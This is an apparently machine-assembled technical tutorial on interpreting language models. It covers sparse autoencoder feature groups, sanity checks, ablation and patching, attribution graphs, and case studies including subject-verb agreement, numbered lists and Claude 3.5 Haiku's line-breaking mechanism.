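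Word predictability made little difference. Overall, the probes still found grammatical links much more accurately than distances between the raw activations did. The probes therefore detect some syntax, but their errors show that closeness between words can be mistaken for syntactic structure. For example, a pair of features that seems to match opening and closing brackets may respond only to brackets that are close together.

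For a group that seems to track open brackets, the following changes to the text separate syntax from these other explanations.

| Change | Alternative it tests | Expected result if the group tracks open brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the program as pseudocode without brackets | Subject matter | The group mostly stops firing |
| Replace names, strings and comments | Vocabulary | It keeps firing |
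| Put a bracket inside a string, as in `"("` | The character itself | It doesn't treat that bracket as open |
| Compare matching and non-matching brackets the same distance apart | Nearness | It responds differently to the two |

### Labels and random baselines

Automatic labels can make an accidental group look meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) labelled the features that best predicted the answers in a range of classification datasets. Some of the labels were wrong, and some of the features seemed unrelated to what the dataset was about.

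The usual check on a label is to give it to a language model and see how well the model predicts where the feature fires. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

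The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers activated on more distinct tokens, as one would expect if they became more abstract. In the random models, features in both early and late layers tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves or even amplifies. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

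Comparing against a random model matters especially for syntax, because many syntactic properties coincide with particular tokens. An SAE trained on a random model could well have accurately labeled features for brackets, colons and runs of spaces, and these would fire together wherever those tokens occur near each other in code. If the same group appears in a random model, the text and the tokenizer are enough to explain it.

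Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. They froze the decoder vectors at random values in one version and the encoder at random values in another. In a third, the decoder vectors could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, features from this third version had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The two SAEs also scored about the same on editing the model's factual answers.

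The third version is less random than it sounds, since a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a new direction. The fully frozen versions were worse at reconstruction, explaining about 60 per cent of the variance compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary SAE. But about 30 per cent of the features with a frozen encoder still had label scores above 0.7, so a good label score is weak evidence that training found the right features.

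An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without recovering the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE may therefore reconstruct activations on code well and still lack features for rare constructions.

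### A checklist for a proposed group

The first check needs no new text, and the last works properly only once, so the order matters.

1. Shuffled baseline. Within each document, shift each feature's record of firings by a random number of tokens, wrapping round at the end, and run the grouping again. This preserves how often each feature fires in each document but destroys the alignment between features. The claim fails if the shuffled data produce groups as large and as strongly linked as the real one. In that case, the features may share documents without having any closer relation.

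2. Second corpus. Repeat the count on code from another source, without duplicate files or licence headers, and for one programming language at a time. The claim fails if the links fall to the level of the shuffled baseline.

3. Second dictionary. Repeat the analysis with an SAE that had a different random start, and with one of a different width. Earlier work cited by Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs are sensitive to their starting point, so the same features may not reappear. The test is whether some set of features covers the same tokens, perhaps in smaller pieces. The claim fails if no such set exists. A claim that the model learned the group also fails if an SAE trained on a random version of the model produces it too.

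4. Matched forms. Apply the changes in the table above, adapted to the property in question. The claim fails if the group fires just as much when the syntax is gone, or stops firing when only the names have changed.

5. Held-out text. Fix the group's members, the firing threshold and the label in advance, then test them on projects that played no part in the earlier steps. Whole projects are safer than single files, because files in one project often share code. The claim fails if the links are no stronger than in shuffled data, or if a person who has only the label can't predict better than chance where the group will fire.

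## Testing whether a group is part of a circuit

A group can pass all of these checks and still have no effect on the model's output, because later layers may not use it. To find out, a researcher has to change the group's features inside the model and measure the effect on later features or on the prediction.

The measurement has to be a single number. For the code `f(a, b`, where a round bracket is open, it can be the difference in logits suggested earlier for attribution:

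m = logit of `)` − logit of `]`

This is positive when the model prefers the right bracket. Taking the difference cancels out changes that affect all closing brackets equally.

### Removing features

Zero ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, which subtracts aᵢdᵢ (its activation times its decoder vector) from the model's activations. Mean ablation instead sets the feature's activation to its average over a dataset. The group matters for choosing the bracket if ablating it lowers m sharply, while ablating a random group that was equally active hardly changes m.

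Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results. Suppose a feature fires at strength 6 whenever a round bracket is open and never otherwise. If half the prompts in the dataset have an open round bracket, the average is 3, and mean ablation leaves half the signal in place. If all of them do, the average is 6 and mean ablation changes nothing. Mean ablation therefore removes only information that varies within the dataset. Zero ablation removes the whole signal, but it can push the model into states it never reaches on real text.

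Some researchers ablate a feature by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction. This also deletes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so m may fall even if the edited features do nothing. Running the model with the SAE inserted and no features changed shows how much of the fall comes from reconstruction error. Subtracting only the features' contribution from the original activations avoids this error.

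Ablation can also miss a part that has a backup. If two attention heads both carry the type of the open bracket and either one is enough, removing only one changes little.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used ablation to test predictions they made from a feature's weights alone. They multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the matrix that produces the logits, much as Neuronpedia does to list the tokens a feature promotes. They then looked for features that mainly affect the logits of a few closely related tokens, such as "http" and "HTTP". About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualified, though this share depends on the cut-offs they chose.

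They removed 100 of these features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also removed comparison features of matched size that fired at the same position but had no such set of tokens. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, removing the first kind of feature changed the logit of the feature's top token more than removing the comparison feature did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the first kind and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

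The weights are therefore good predictors of direct effects on the output. The remaining three quarters of the features may still matter, for instance by changing which tokens a later attention head attends to. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features promoted a coherent set of tokens. A researcher who finds a bracket group there should measure its effect on later features as well as on the logits.

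### Patching between paired prompts

Patching replaces an activation with the one that the same part has on a different prompt. A suitable pair here is `f(a, b` and `f[a, b`, which differ only in the bracket. The researcher runs both, then runs the first again with the group's activations copied from the second. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of patching a part a as

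IE = m(x_clean | a = a_patch) − m(x_clean)

where x_clean is the first prompt and a_patch is the value that a has on the second. If m is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second, and patching the group brings it down to 1, the effect is −3 out of a possible −8.

Patching is more selective than ablation because it leaves unchanged everything the two prompts share, such as the comma and the fact that the text is code. It also inserts values that the model actually produces. But the other activations come from the first prompt, so the combination may never occur naturally.

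The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, starting from the prompt with the wrong bracket and restoring one part at a time. This helps reveal parts that back each other up. If either of two heads can carry the bracket type alone, corrupting one has little effect, but restoring one may bring back most of the correct behaviour.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every feature separately is too slow for a large dictionary. Attribution patching adapts the earlier gradient-based attributions to paired prompts, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the features:

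IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇ₐm is the rate at which m changes as a changes. The estimate assumes that this rate is constant between the original and patched values of a, which is often false. Suppose a feature affects m only through a later neuron that computes ReLU(a − 3), and patching would raise a from 1 to 5. The true change in the neuron's output is 2, but the gradient at a = 1 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

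Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They instead averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. In the example above, the gradient is zero for half the distance and one for the other half, so the average gives roughly the right answer.

A full patch is still needed to confirm the result of a quick screen, which can also miss features. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) screened features by gradient in the small model Pythia-70M. The screen found three features for plural nouns on one type of sentence but only one of them on another, where full patches showed that the other two also had strong effects. The screen also missed features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the researchers patched every feature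 in the dictionaries for those models' embeddings, 16,384 in one and 32,768 in the other.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph covers the links between features on a single prompt and usually relies on a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the input to the MLP at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the prompt and record which transcoder features fire.
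2. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on this prompt. The links between features are then linear, so a feature's contribution to a later one is its activation times a fixed weight.
3. Add error nodes for the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to predict.
4. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the output.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular position. This is a serious gap for bracket matching, where much of the task is finding the right opening bracket. The graph is also a hypothesis about the original model, and the researcher still has to test it by ablating or patching its features. The line-breaking study in the next section does this.

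The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that was already partly understood. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, using MLP neurons that promote years after the one given. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, built a graph for this prompt, and tested the most influential features on about 100 versions of it with different starting years.

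The features were relevant but did not match the known neurons. One of the most influential features fired on later dates in texts full of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. In the 1711 prompt, it correctly promoted years after 12. But it promoted roughly the same years whatever the starting year was, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature worked only for starting years between 6 and 14, and promoted completions from about 10 to 30.

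A graph from a single prompt can therefore pick out features that give the right answer on that prompt without computing the general rule. A bracket feature found on `f(a, b` might promote `)` in any function call. Testing the feature on many prompts, including some where a different bracket is open, would show whether it does. The Goodfire researchers also selected the features they describe by hand, so their examples do not show how common each kind of feature is.

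### Faithfulness and completeness

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, two scores measure how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. Let m(C) be the average of m when everything outside C is mean-ablated, and m(∅) the average when everything is. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M∖C is the model with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the job alone. Its completeness score is 0, because nothing outside it can. Suppose m(M) is 5, m(∅) is 1, m(C) is 4 and m(M∖C) is 2. Faithfulness is then 3/4 and completeness is 1/4, so the circuit does most of the work but something outside it can do part.

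Backups are the main reason to report both faithfulness and completeness. If two heads can each do the whole job and the circuit includes only one, its faithfulness and completeness scores are both 1. A researcher who reported only faithfulness would wrongly conclude that the circuit was the whole mechanism.

Both scores depend on the choice of prompts and the ablation method. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because parts of the model in earlier layers often respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained new words. A circuit found on short template sentences may fail on real documents.

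### Steering groups that co-activate across layers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested groups found by co-activation directly. They ran short prompts through Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer's residual stream, and built the groups in four steps:

1. Keep every feature that is among the five strongest in its layer on at least one token.
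2. Link features in adjacent layers if the correlation between their activations across the prompt is above 0.9.
3. Drop features that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large corpus.
4. Treat each piece that is still connected as a group.

A correlation of 0.9 is less demanding here than it sounds, because two features that fire only on the same single token of the prompt have a correlation of exactly 1. The residual stream also carries information forward from layer to layer, so some groups may be a single signal that appears in several dictionaries. The group for China, for example, spans nearly all the layers.

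Each prompt combined a concept with a relation, such as "China" with "capital city". The researchers ablated each group and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted. Usually only two or three groups had a large effect. The researchers then manually chose the groups that seemed to represent each concept and relation, sometimes merging several.

To steer the model, they ablated the groups for what the prompt asked about and amplified the groups for something else. For instance, when a prompt asked for the language of China, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group made the model answer "English". They worded these prompts differently from the ones in which they had found the groups, which makes the test stricter.

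| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts (capital, currency, language) | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation (Spanish, French, German) | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation (five operations) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Steering with only the most influential feature for each concept or relation also worked fairly well on country facts, with success rates of 83, 83 and 75 per cent. The full groups therefore work better, but one feature in each accounts for much of the effect.

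The country groups were quite specific. Ablating them left accuracy on verbs at 100 per cent and on translation at 93 per cent. Ablating the verb groups affected other tasks more, reducing accuracy on country facts to 73 per cent and on translation to 64 per cent.

In the verb task, which is the closest to syntax, steering towards the "first letter" operation worked 81 per cent of the time and steering towards capitalisation worked 31 per cent of the time. Steering towards the past tense, synonyms or antonyms never worked.

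But the model could still form past tenses. When the prompt asked for the past tense of one verb and the researchers swapped in the group for another, the model gave the new verb's past tense in 61 per cent of cases. For example, it could answer "broke" when the prompt asked about "understand". The past-tense operation still ran on whichever verb it received, but the method had not found a group that could trigger it.

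Deng and colleagues suggest that an operation as general as the past tense may have no dedicated features and may depend on attention heads instead. Alternatively, their filter could have removed past-tense features, since the past tense is so common that these features may fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens. The same filter would probably remove general features for newlines and brackets. In preliminary tests, ablating the features above the threshold made the output syntactically incoherent, so some of these features are important for form.

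Swapping the verb in a capitalisation prompt failed in a different way. It worked only 18 per cent of the time, and the model usually produced the new verb without the capital. Perhaps the amplified group promoted the lower-case word so strongly that it overrode the capitalisation operation.

The correct closing bracket depends on which bracket was opened. A group of features that promotes every closing bracket would pass a steering test that accepts any of them. A better test swaps the group's activations between prompts with different open brackets and checks whether the model's choice of closing bracket changes to match.

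### Subject-verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement was an early test of circuits made of SAE features. Marks and colleagues gave Pythia-70M sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb form. When the researchers used neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 to account for half of it.

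That comparison looks weaker now. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work compared features with the individual coordinates of an MLP's output. The paper instead used the neurons inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear function, and found circuits about 100 times smaller than those using MLP outputs for the same sentences in Llama 3.1 8B.

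They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier for a given prompt. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly as few as with SAE features. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error. A small circuit alone is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has found the right units.

Marks and colleagues examined an agreement circuit that they kept to 86 nodes so that people could label them all. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the start of a phrase or clause after the subject and helped carry the subject's number to the end of that phrase or clause. The account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depended on parts that the circuit left out.

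Solinsky and Pakhomov went further with the same small model. They scored its preference for singular over plural across 367 pairs of verb forms, because "is" and "are" alone could reflect something else about those words. They kept features whose activations clearly differed between singular and plural subjects, then patched each one between matched sentences. For the effect of one feature on another, they measured

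strength = (value after patching − plural value) / (singular value − plural value)

where both values are for the later feature. A strength of 1 means that patching one feature in the plural sentence moves the later feature all the way to its singular value. For the link from a plural-noun feature on the subject to a plural-verb feature on the last word, the average strength was 0.75.

Nearly all the number features the researchers found fired on plurals. The model seems to default to a singular verb and to produce a plural one when a plural noun suppresses that default. They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a plural feature usually had a stronger effect than adding one in Pythia and Gemma, but not consistently in Llama.

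In the sentences with a phrase or clause after the subject, number information reached the verb by two routes, one straight from the subject to the last word and the other through the word just after the subject. The second route also explained many of the model's mistakes. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but a feature that promotes plural verbs fires throughout the clause because "lawyers" is plural. Removing this feature from the last word made the model favour singular verbs more strongly. Predicting an error and then reducing it is better evidence for a circuit than showing that its features fire in the right places.

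Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers switched it on at the end of a sentence. In normal use, though, it tracked the noun inside the clause, so the model was not using it for agreement with the main subject. Successful steering therefore shows what a feature can do, but researchers still have to check when it fires without intervention. This check is also needed for the groups in Gemma 2 2B.

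Some of the features that fired together were near-duplicates. Two plural-noun features had almost the same effects on everything later in the model, and two plural-verb features were active together in every context. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split single features in two. If so, each group affects the output but contains only one functional component.

They could not explain how the model finds the subject. They trained an SAE on the queries and keys of one important attention head, then removed the features from the query one at a time. Removing a feature weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half for about 11.0 per cent of the features, compared with 11.6 per cent of random directions. The features did no better than random directions on this test even though the SAE reconstructed its inputs very accurately.

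### Continuing a numbered list

After three numbered items, a model should start the next line with 4:

```
1. Milk
2. Eggs
3. Bread
```

Induction heads are one mechanism that helps a model predict repeated text. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to be predicted next. This mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each token what the previous token was. The later head attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

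A simple induction head copies what followed earlier line breaks, so it would wrongly predict 2 or 3 in this list. The model also has to identify the latest number and work out the next one.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for this step in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts placed numerals, number words or months among other words, as in "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." They removed attention heads and MLPs one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average on prompts where the sequence was scrambled, and kept those needed to maintain 80 per cent of performance. The circuits for the three types of sequence shared several heads. The table gives each head's suggested role and how much performance fell when the researchers removed it from the circuit.

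| Head | Suggested role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 (layer 4, head 4) | Links neighbouring members of an ordered sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Carries the sequence to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Attends to the latest member and promotes the next | 35% | 28% | 43% |

The MLP in layer 9 mattered most, with a fall of more than 90 per cent. The right answer usually became the model's leading prediction only after this MLP. Lan and colleagues therefore think that the MLP is mainly responsible for finding the next member, and that head 9.1 may only strengthen the answer or act as a backup. They also found several slightly different circuits that performed about equally well, as would be expected if the model had backups.

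They found similar heads in Llama 2 7B. Removing the sequence heads made the model fail on 96 to 100 per cent of number sequences, including those that went up in steps of 10 or 100. Removing random heads made it fail on 3 to 28 per cent. But removing the sequence heads also ruined two-digit addition and subtraction, so these heads are not specific to lists.

In a later study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn an irregular pattern of steps from the prompt. They wrote sequences in which no number repeated but the differences between neighbouring numbers did. For example, differences of +2, −5 and +7 would repeat later in the sequence from a different starting number. The model could not get the right answer by copying an earlier number, but it could by adding an earlier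 difference to the latest number.

The model's average error was 4.27, which is not much better than repeating the last number. That would give an average error of about 5, because the differences ranged from 1 to 9 in either direction. The model may still have given many exact answers and made a few large errors. The researchers ran their causal test on 100 sequences that the model had continued correctly.

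The researchers patched activations from these sequences into one that only repeated 100. When they copied the activations at the position that should hold the relevant difference, from about layer 14 onwards, the model became more likely to predict 100 plus that difference. This suggests that Llama 3.1 8B stores differences and can reuse them, as an induction head reuses tokens. They also copied the last token's queries, which directed the model's attention. The test is therefore better evidence of what the model retrieves from that position than of how it finds the position.

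Either mechanism would give 4 after 1, 2 and 3. Neither study tested a real numbered list, with line breaks and items of different lengths, or linked these mechanisms to SAE features for lists. To do both with patching, a researcher could write the same three items twice, numbered 1 to 3 in one version and 5 to 7 in the other. They could then copy the activations of a group of list features from the second version into the first. If the group encodes the current item number, the model's prediction should move from 4 towards 8. If it only marks the text as a list, the prediction should stay at 4.

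## Line breaking, traced from feature groups to a mechanism

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study by Anthropic researchers first published in October 2025, traces one group of co-activating features in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the tokens that activate them to the model's output. The features track the current position in a line of text, and the model uses them to determine when to start a new line.

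Much of the text that models train on, including emails, source code and court rulings, has lines of limited width. A new line begins whenever the next word would not fit. In this invented passage the limit is 30 characters:

```
The ferry leaves the island at
noon and reaches the mainland
a little before two unless
```

The last line has 26 characters so far, which leaves 4. With a space before it, "the" takes four characters and would fit, but "storms" takes seven, so a line break would have to come first. To get this right, a model needs the number of characters so far, the line width, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word. The model receives tokens as plain numbers, with no record of how many characters each contains.

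The model also has to infer the width from earlier lines. The first line here shows that 30 characters fit. The second stopped at 29 because the next word would have brought it to 31, so 31 do not fit. Together, these lines fix the width at exactly 30, but most passages leave a range of possible widths. The researchers did not establish how well Haiku combines such clues, but when they rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

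Their main example is a passage about choosing a metal, with lines of up to 50 characters. The last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum.", takes up ten with the space before it and the full stop, so the correct next token is a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

An attribution graph for this prompt suggested that features for the count and the width first activate features for the characters remaining, which then combine with features for the predicted word to make a line break more likely. The researchers then studied each step separately.

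### Ten features along one curve

To find the features that track the count, the researchers measured each feature's average activation at every distance from the last line break. Ten of the crosscoder's 10 million features rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. Two of them fire on the word "called" in the metal passage. One covers about 35 to 55 characters and the other about 45 to 65. The true count at that word is 42, just below the second range, so these ranges are approximate. Features that fire later in the line cover wider ranges.

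For most character counts, two neighbouring features fire together, and sometimes three do. Suppose one feature is strongest at 40 characters and the next at 55. At 40, the reconstruction points along the first feature's decoder vector. Between 40 and 55, the first feature weakens while the second strengthens, so their sum moves gradually from one vector to the other. Across all ten features in order, these transitions form a continuous path through activation space. When a dictionary covers a curve in pieces, only neighbouring features should therefore co-activate.

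The researchers confirmed this without using the features. They averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components explained 95 per cent of the variance, and in the space of those components the averages formed a twisting curve, called a feature manifold. Reconstructions from the ten features alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors.

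A group like this can look weak in a table of co-activation scores. Suppose each feature fires on a fifth of all tokens and shares half of those tokens with each neighbour. Neighbours then fire together on 10 per cent of tokens, compared with 4 per cent by chance, and have a phi of 0.38. Features that are not neighbours never fire together and have a phi of −0.25. In a chain of ten features, only 9 of the 45 pairs are neighbours, so the average phi is negative. A search for connected pieces would still recover the chain, but a method that requires all members to fire together would break it up. The web-address group in GPT-2 Small may be a shorter chain of the same kind.

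*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can cover a curve. A small, fixed set of features may fire at every point, so they all co-activate. Each feature may instead fire only on its own stretch of the curve, so the features exclude one another. In between, a larger set of partly redundant features overlaps, producing a mixture of positive and negative links. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five designs mostly gave this mixture on curves for quantities such as years.

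To find such groups without knowing the quantity in advance, Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. It gives each combination of firings a probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

where s_i is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and the first sum covers each pair once. The value h_i accounts for how often the feature fires. J_ij measures the direct link between two features after allowing for all the others, which ordinary correlations do not do. A strong J of either sign counts as a link, so features that exclude one another can still end up in the same group.

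They tested this on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising links and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires when another does) separated the three sets most clearly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to separate them. Nine features are too few to settle which measure is best. Bhalla and colleagues also call such grouping unreliable, because features that respond to several things make the links less clear.

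The Anthropic researchers also tested whether Haiku uses the curve. When they removed the curve's main directions from one early layer, Haiku's loss increased greatly where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

They also changed the count directly, by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters at the end of the metal passage and adding the average for some other count. They did this in three adjacent early layers and adjusted the previous word's count to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line, so Haiku uses the position along the curve.

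### Finding the end of the line

Haiku next has to compare the count with the width. Line-break tokens have their own features for the length of the line that just ended. An attention head at the current word can therefore compare its query, which contains the count, with the key of an earlier line break, which contains the width.

The comparison would fail if each quantity were just a number along one direction. A dot product would then multiply the two, and 42 × 50 gives the same result as 35 × 60, although 8 characters remain in the first case and 25 in the second. A curve avoids this problem. In a simplified version, count i and width k are points on a circle, at angles of 2i and 2k degrees. If a head rotates the counts forward by 8 characters, the dot product is

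cos( 2° × (k − i − 8) )

This is largest when exactly 8 characters remain, whatever the width.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports that heads in Haiku, which it calls boundary heads, do something similar. The researchers trained linear probes to recognise each count and each width, then compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, each count aligned best with the equal width, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After the researchers applied one boundary head's query and key matrices, each count aligned almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The boundary head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

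An ordinary attribution graph holds attention fixed, so the researchers found the boundary heads by also splitting the attention score into pairs of features. The strongest pair combined a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters with one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

A single circle separates nearby counts poorly. In the formula above, a line of width 50 scores 1 at a count of 42 and 0.97 at 49. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which separates nearby counts better. They also cause ringing, in which vectors for nearby counts are similar, those further apart have negative cosine similarity, and those further apart still are slightly similar again. The researchers got the same pattern by squeezing 150 points on an ideal circle into five dimensions. The features' decoder vectors also have this pattern, so a search by direction could find weak links between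 features for distant parts of a line.

Haiku also improves resolution by using several boundary heads with different offsets. One head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters, and a third's between 5 and 15. With 8 characters left, as in the metal passage, the third head's output distinguishes this distance from 17. Together the three outputs form a curve with a distinct point for each distance, and two components account for 92 per cent of its variance. As before, removing these two dimensions mainly affected line-break prediction, and replacing the estimate of characters remaining changed the probability of a break.

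Heads may play a similar role in other tasks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes three heads in layer 18 of a model that has to write a sentence of a given length. Their combined output grows steadily as the sentence approaches that length and peaks just before it. But the size of a head's output is only indirect evidence of what the head computes.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

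About a third of the way through Haiku, features respond to the approaching end of the line regardless of which word comes next. Features in later layers also depend on the next word. Some fire only when the likely next word is too long for the space left, and raise the probability of a line break. Others fire when the word just fits, and lower it. In the graph for the metal passage, the most influential feature fires when the word is too long. Its two largest inputs were a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line.

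To see how the two quantities combine, the researchers averaged activations about 90 per cent of the way through the model, for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token. The two sets of averages varied along nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps the quantities separate. If both used the same direction, they would add up. The total would be 18 whether 8 characters remain and the word needs 10, or 10 remain and the word needs 8, but only the first case requires a break.

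With separate directions, a later layer can subtract one quantity from the other:

length of next word − characters remaining > 0

For "aluminum." this gives 10 − 8 = 2, so the line should break. For "tin" it gives 4 − 8 = −4, so the word fits. Geometrically, a flat boundary separates the cases that need a break from those that don't.

The researchers took this boundary from the averages and tested it on individual tokens in real text. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Some errors arise because Haiku doesn't always predict the right next word, and the classifier used only three dimensions.

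This part of the explanation is less complete than the earlier steps because it covers the length of only one token, and a long word may consist of several. Haiku also does not seem to check every possible next word and move the probability of all those that don't fit to the line break, though in principle it could. The researchers compared its predictions with its predictions on the same text without line breaks, and the differences did not match this procedure.

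### How the first two layers count characters

Haiku's initial token vectors encode the length of each token, and attention heads add these lengths up. Attention has about four times as much effect on the count as the MLPs, which the researchers left out of their analysis.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* first shows how one hypothetical head could count the characters since the last line break. Each token after the line break gets a fixed share of the attention, say 0.05, and the line break gets the rest. The head outputs zero for the line break and, for every other token, a vector whose magnitude is proportional to the token's number of characters. After tokens of 4, 6 and 3 characters, the magnitude of its total output is proportional to 0.05 × 13 = 0.65. This works for up to 20 tokens, which together use all the attention. But the output always points in the same direction, so one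 such head can't produce a curve.

The real heads make rougher estimates and divide the line among them. One head in the first layer works as follows:

1. For about the first four tokens of a line, it attends only to the line break. It then promotes counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80.
2. Further along, it spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. When none is left on the line break, it promotes a count of about 40, roughly eight tokens of five characters each.
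3. It corrects this estimate for the tokens it attends to, lowering it if they are short and raising it if they are long.

Other heads make the same switch at different distances. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the lines point in different directions. As one head after another switches, the sum of their outputs changes direction and forms a curve. Heads in the second layer refine this first estimate.

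The combined output of five important heads in the first layer accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in the count (an R² of 0.93). Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these scores would correspond to typical errors of about 11.5 and 7.5 characters. Probes on the full activations after the second layer had a typical error of 5, which is still too large to distinguish 8 remaining characters from 10 reliably. The representation becomes sharper over the next two layers, which should make that distinction easier.

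Haiku seems to compute the line width by a similar process, with a partly different set of heads. How it combines the lengths of several earlier lines is still unknown. It might use the longest line, or an average that favours recent lines.

### Character pairs that disturb the count

If the heads measure a line from the previous line break, drawing their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. The researchers looked for something that would do this by checking what else the counting heads do. In diffs, which record changes to code, some of these heads attend from a line break to the marker `@@`, which precedes a new stretch of code.

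The researchers then put `@@` into the metal passage without changing the length of the line. The heads now attended to `@@` as well as to the earlier line break, which disrupted Haiku's prediction of a break. They compare the effect to a visual illusion in which surrounding marks make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

To see how specific this effect was, they inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely token. A few pairs had a much larger effect: `@@`, `>>`, `}}`, `||`, `;|`, two backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Nearly all of these occur in code or are used to separate pieces of text. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

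Inserting the `@@` marker also changed Haiku's answer when the researchers asked which of two pieces of text was shorter, regardless of the order of the options. If the text after the marker was still longer than the other option, Haiku chose the other option. We would expect both results if Haiku measured length from the marker.

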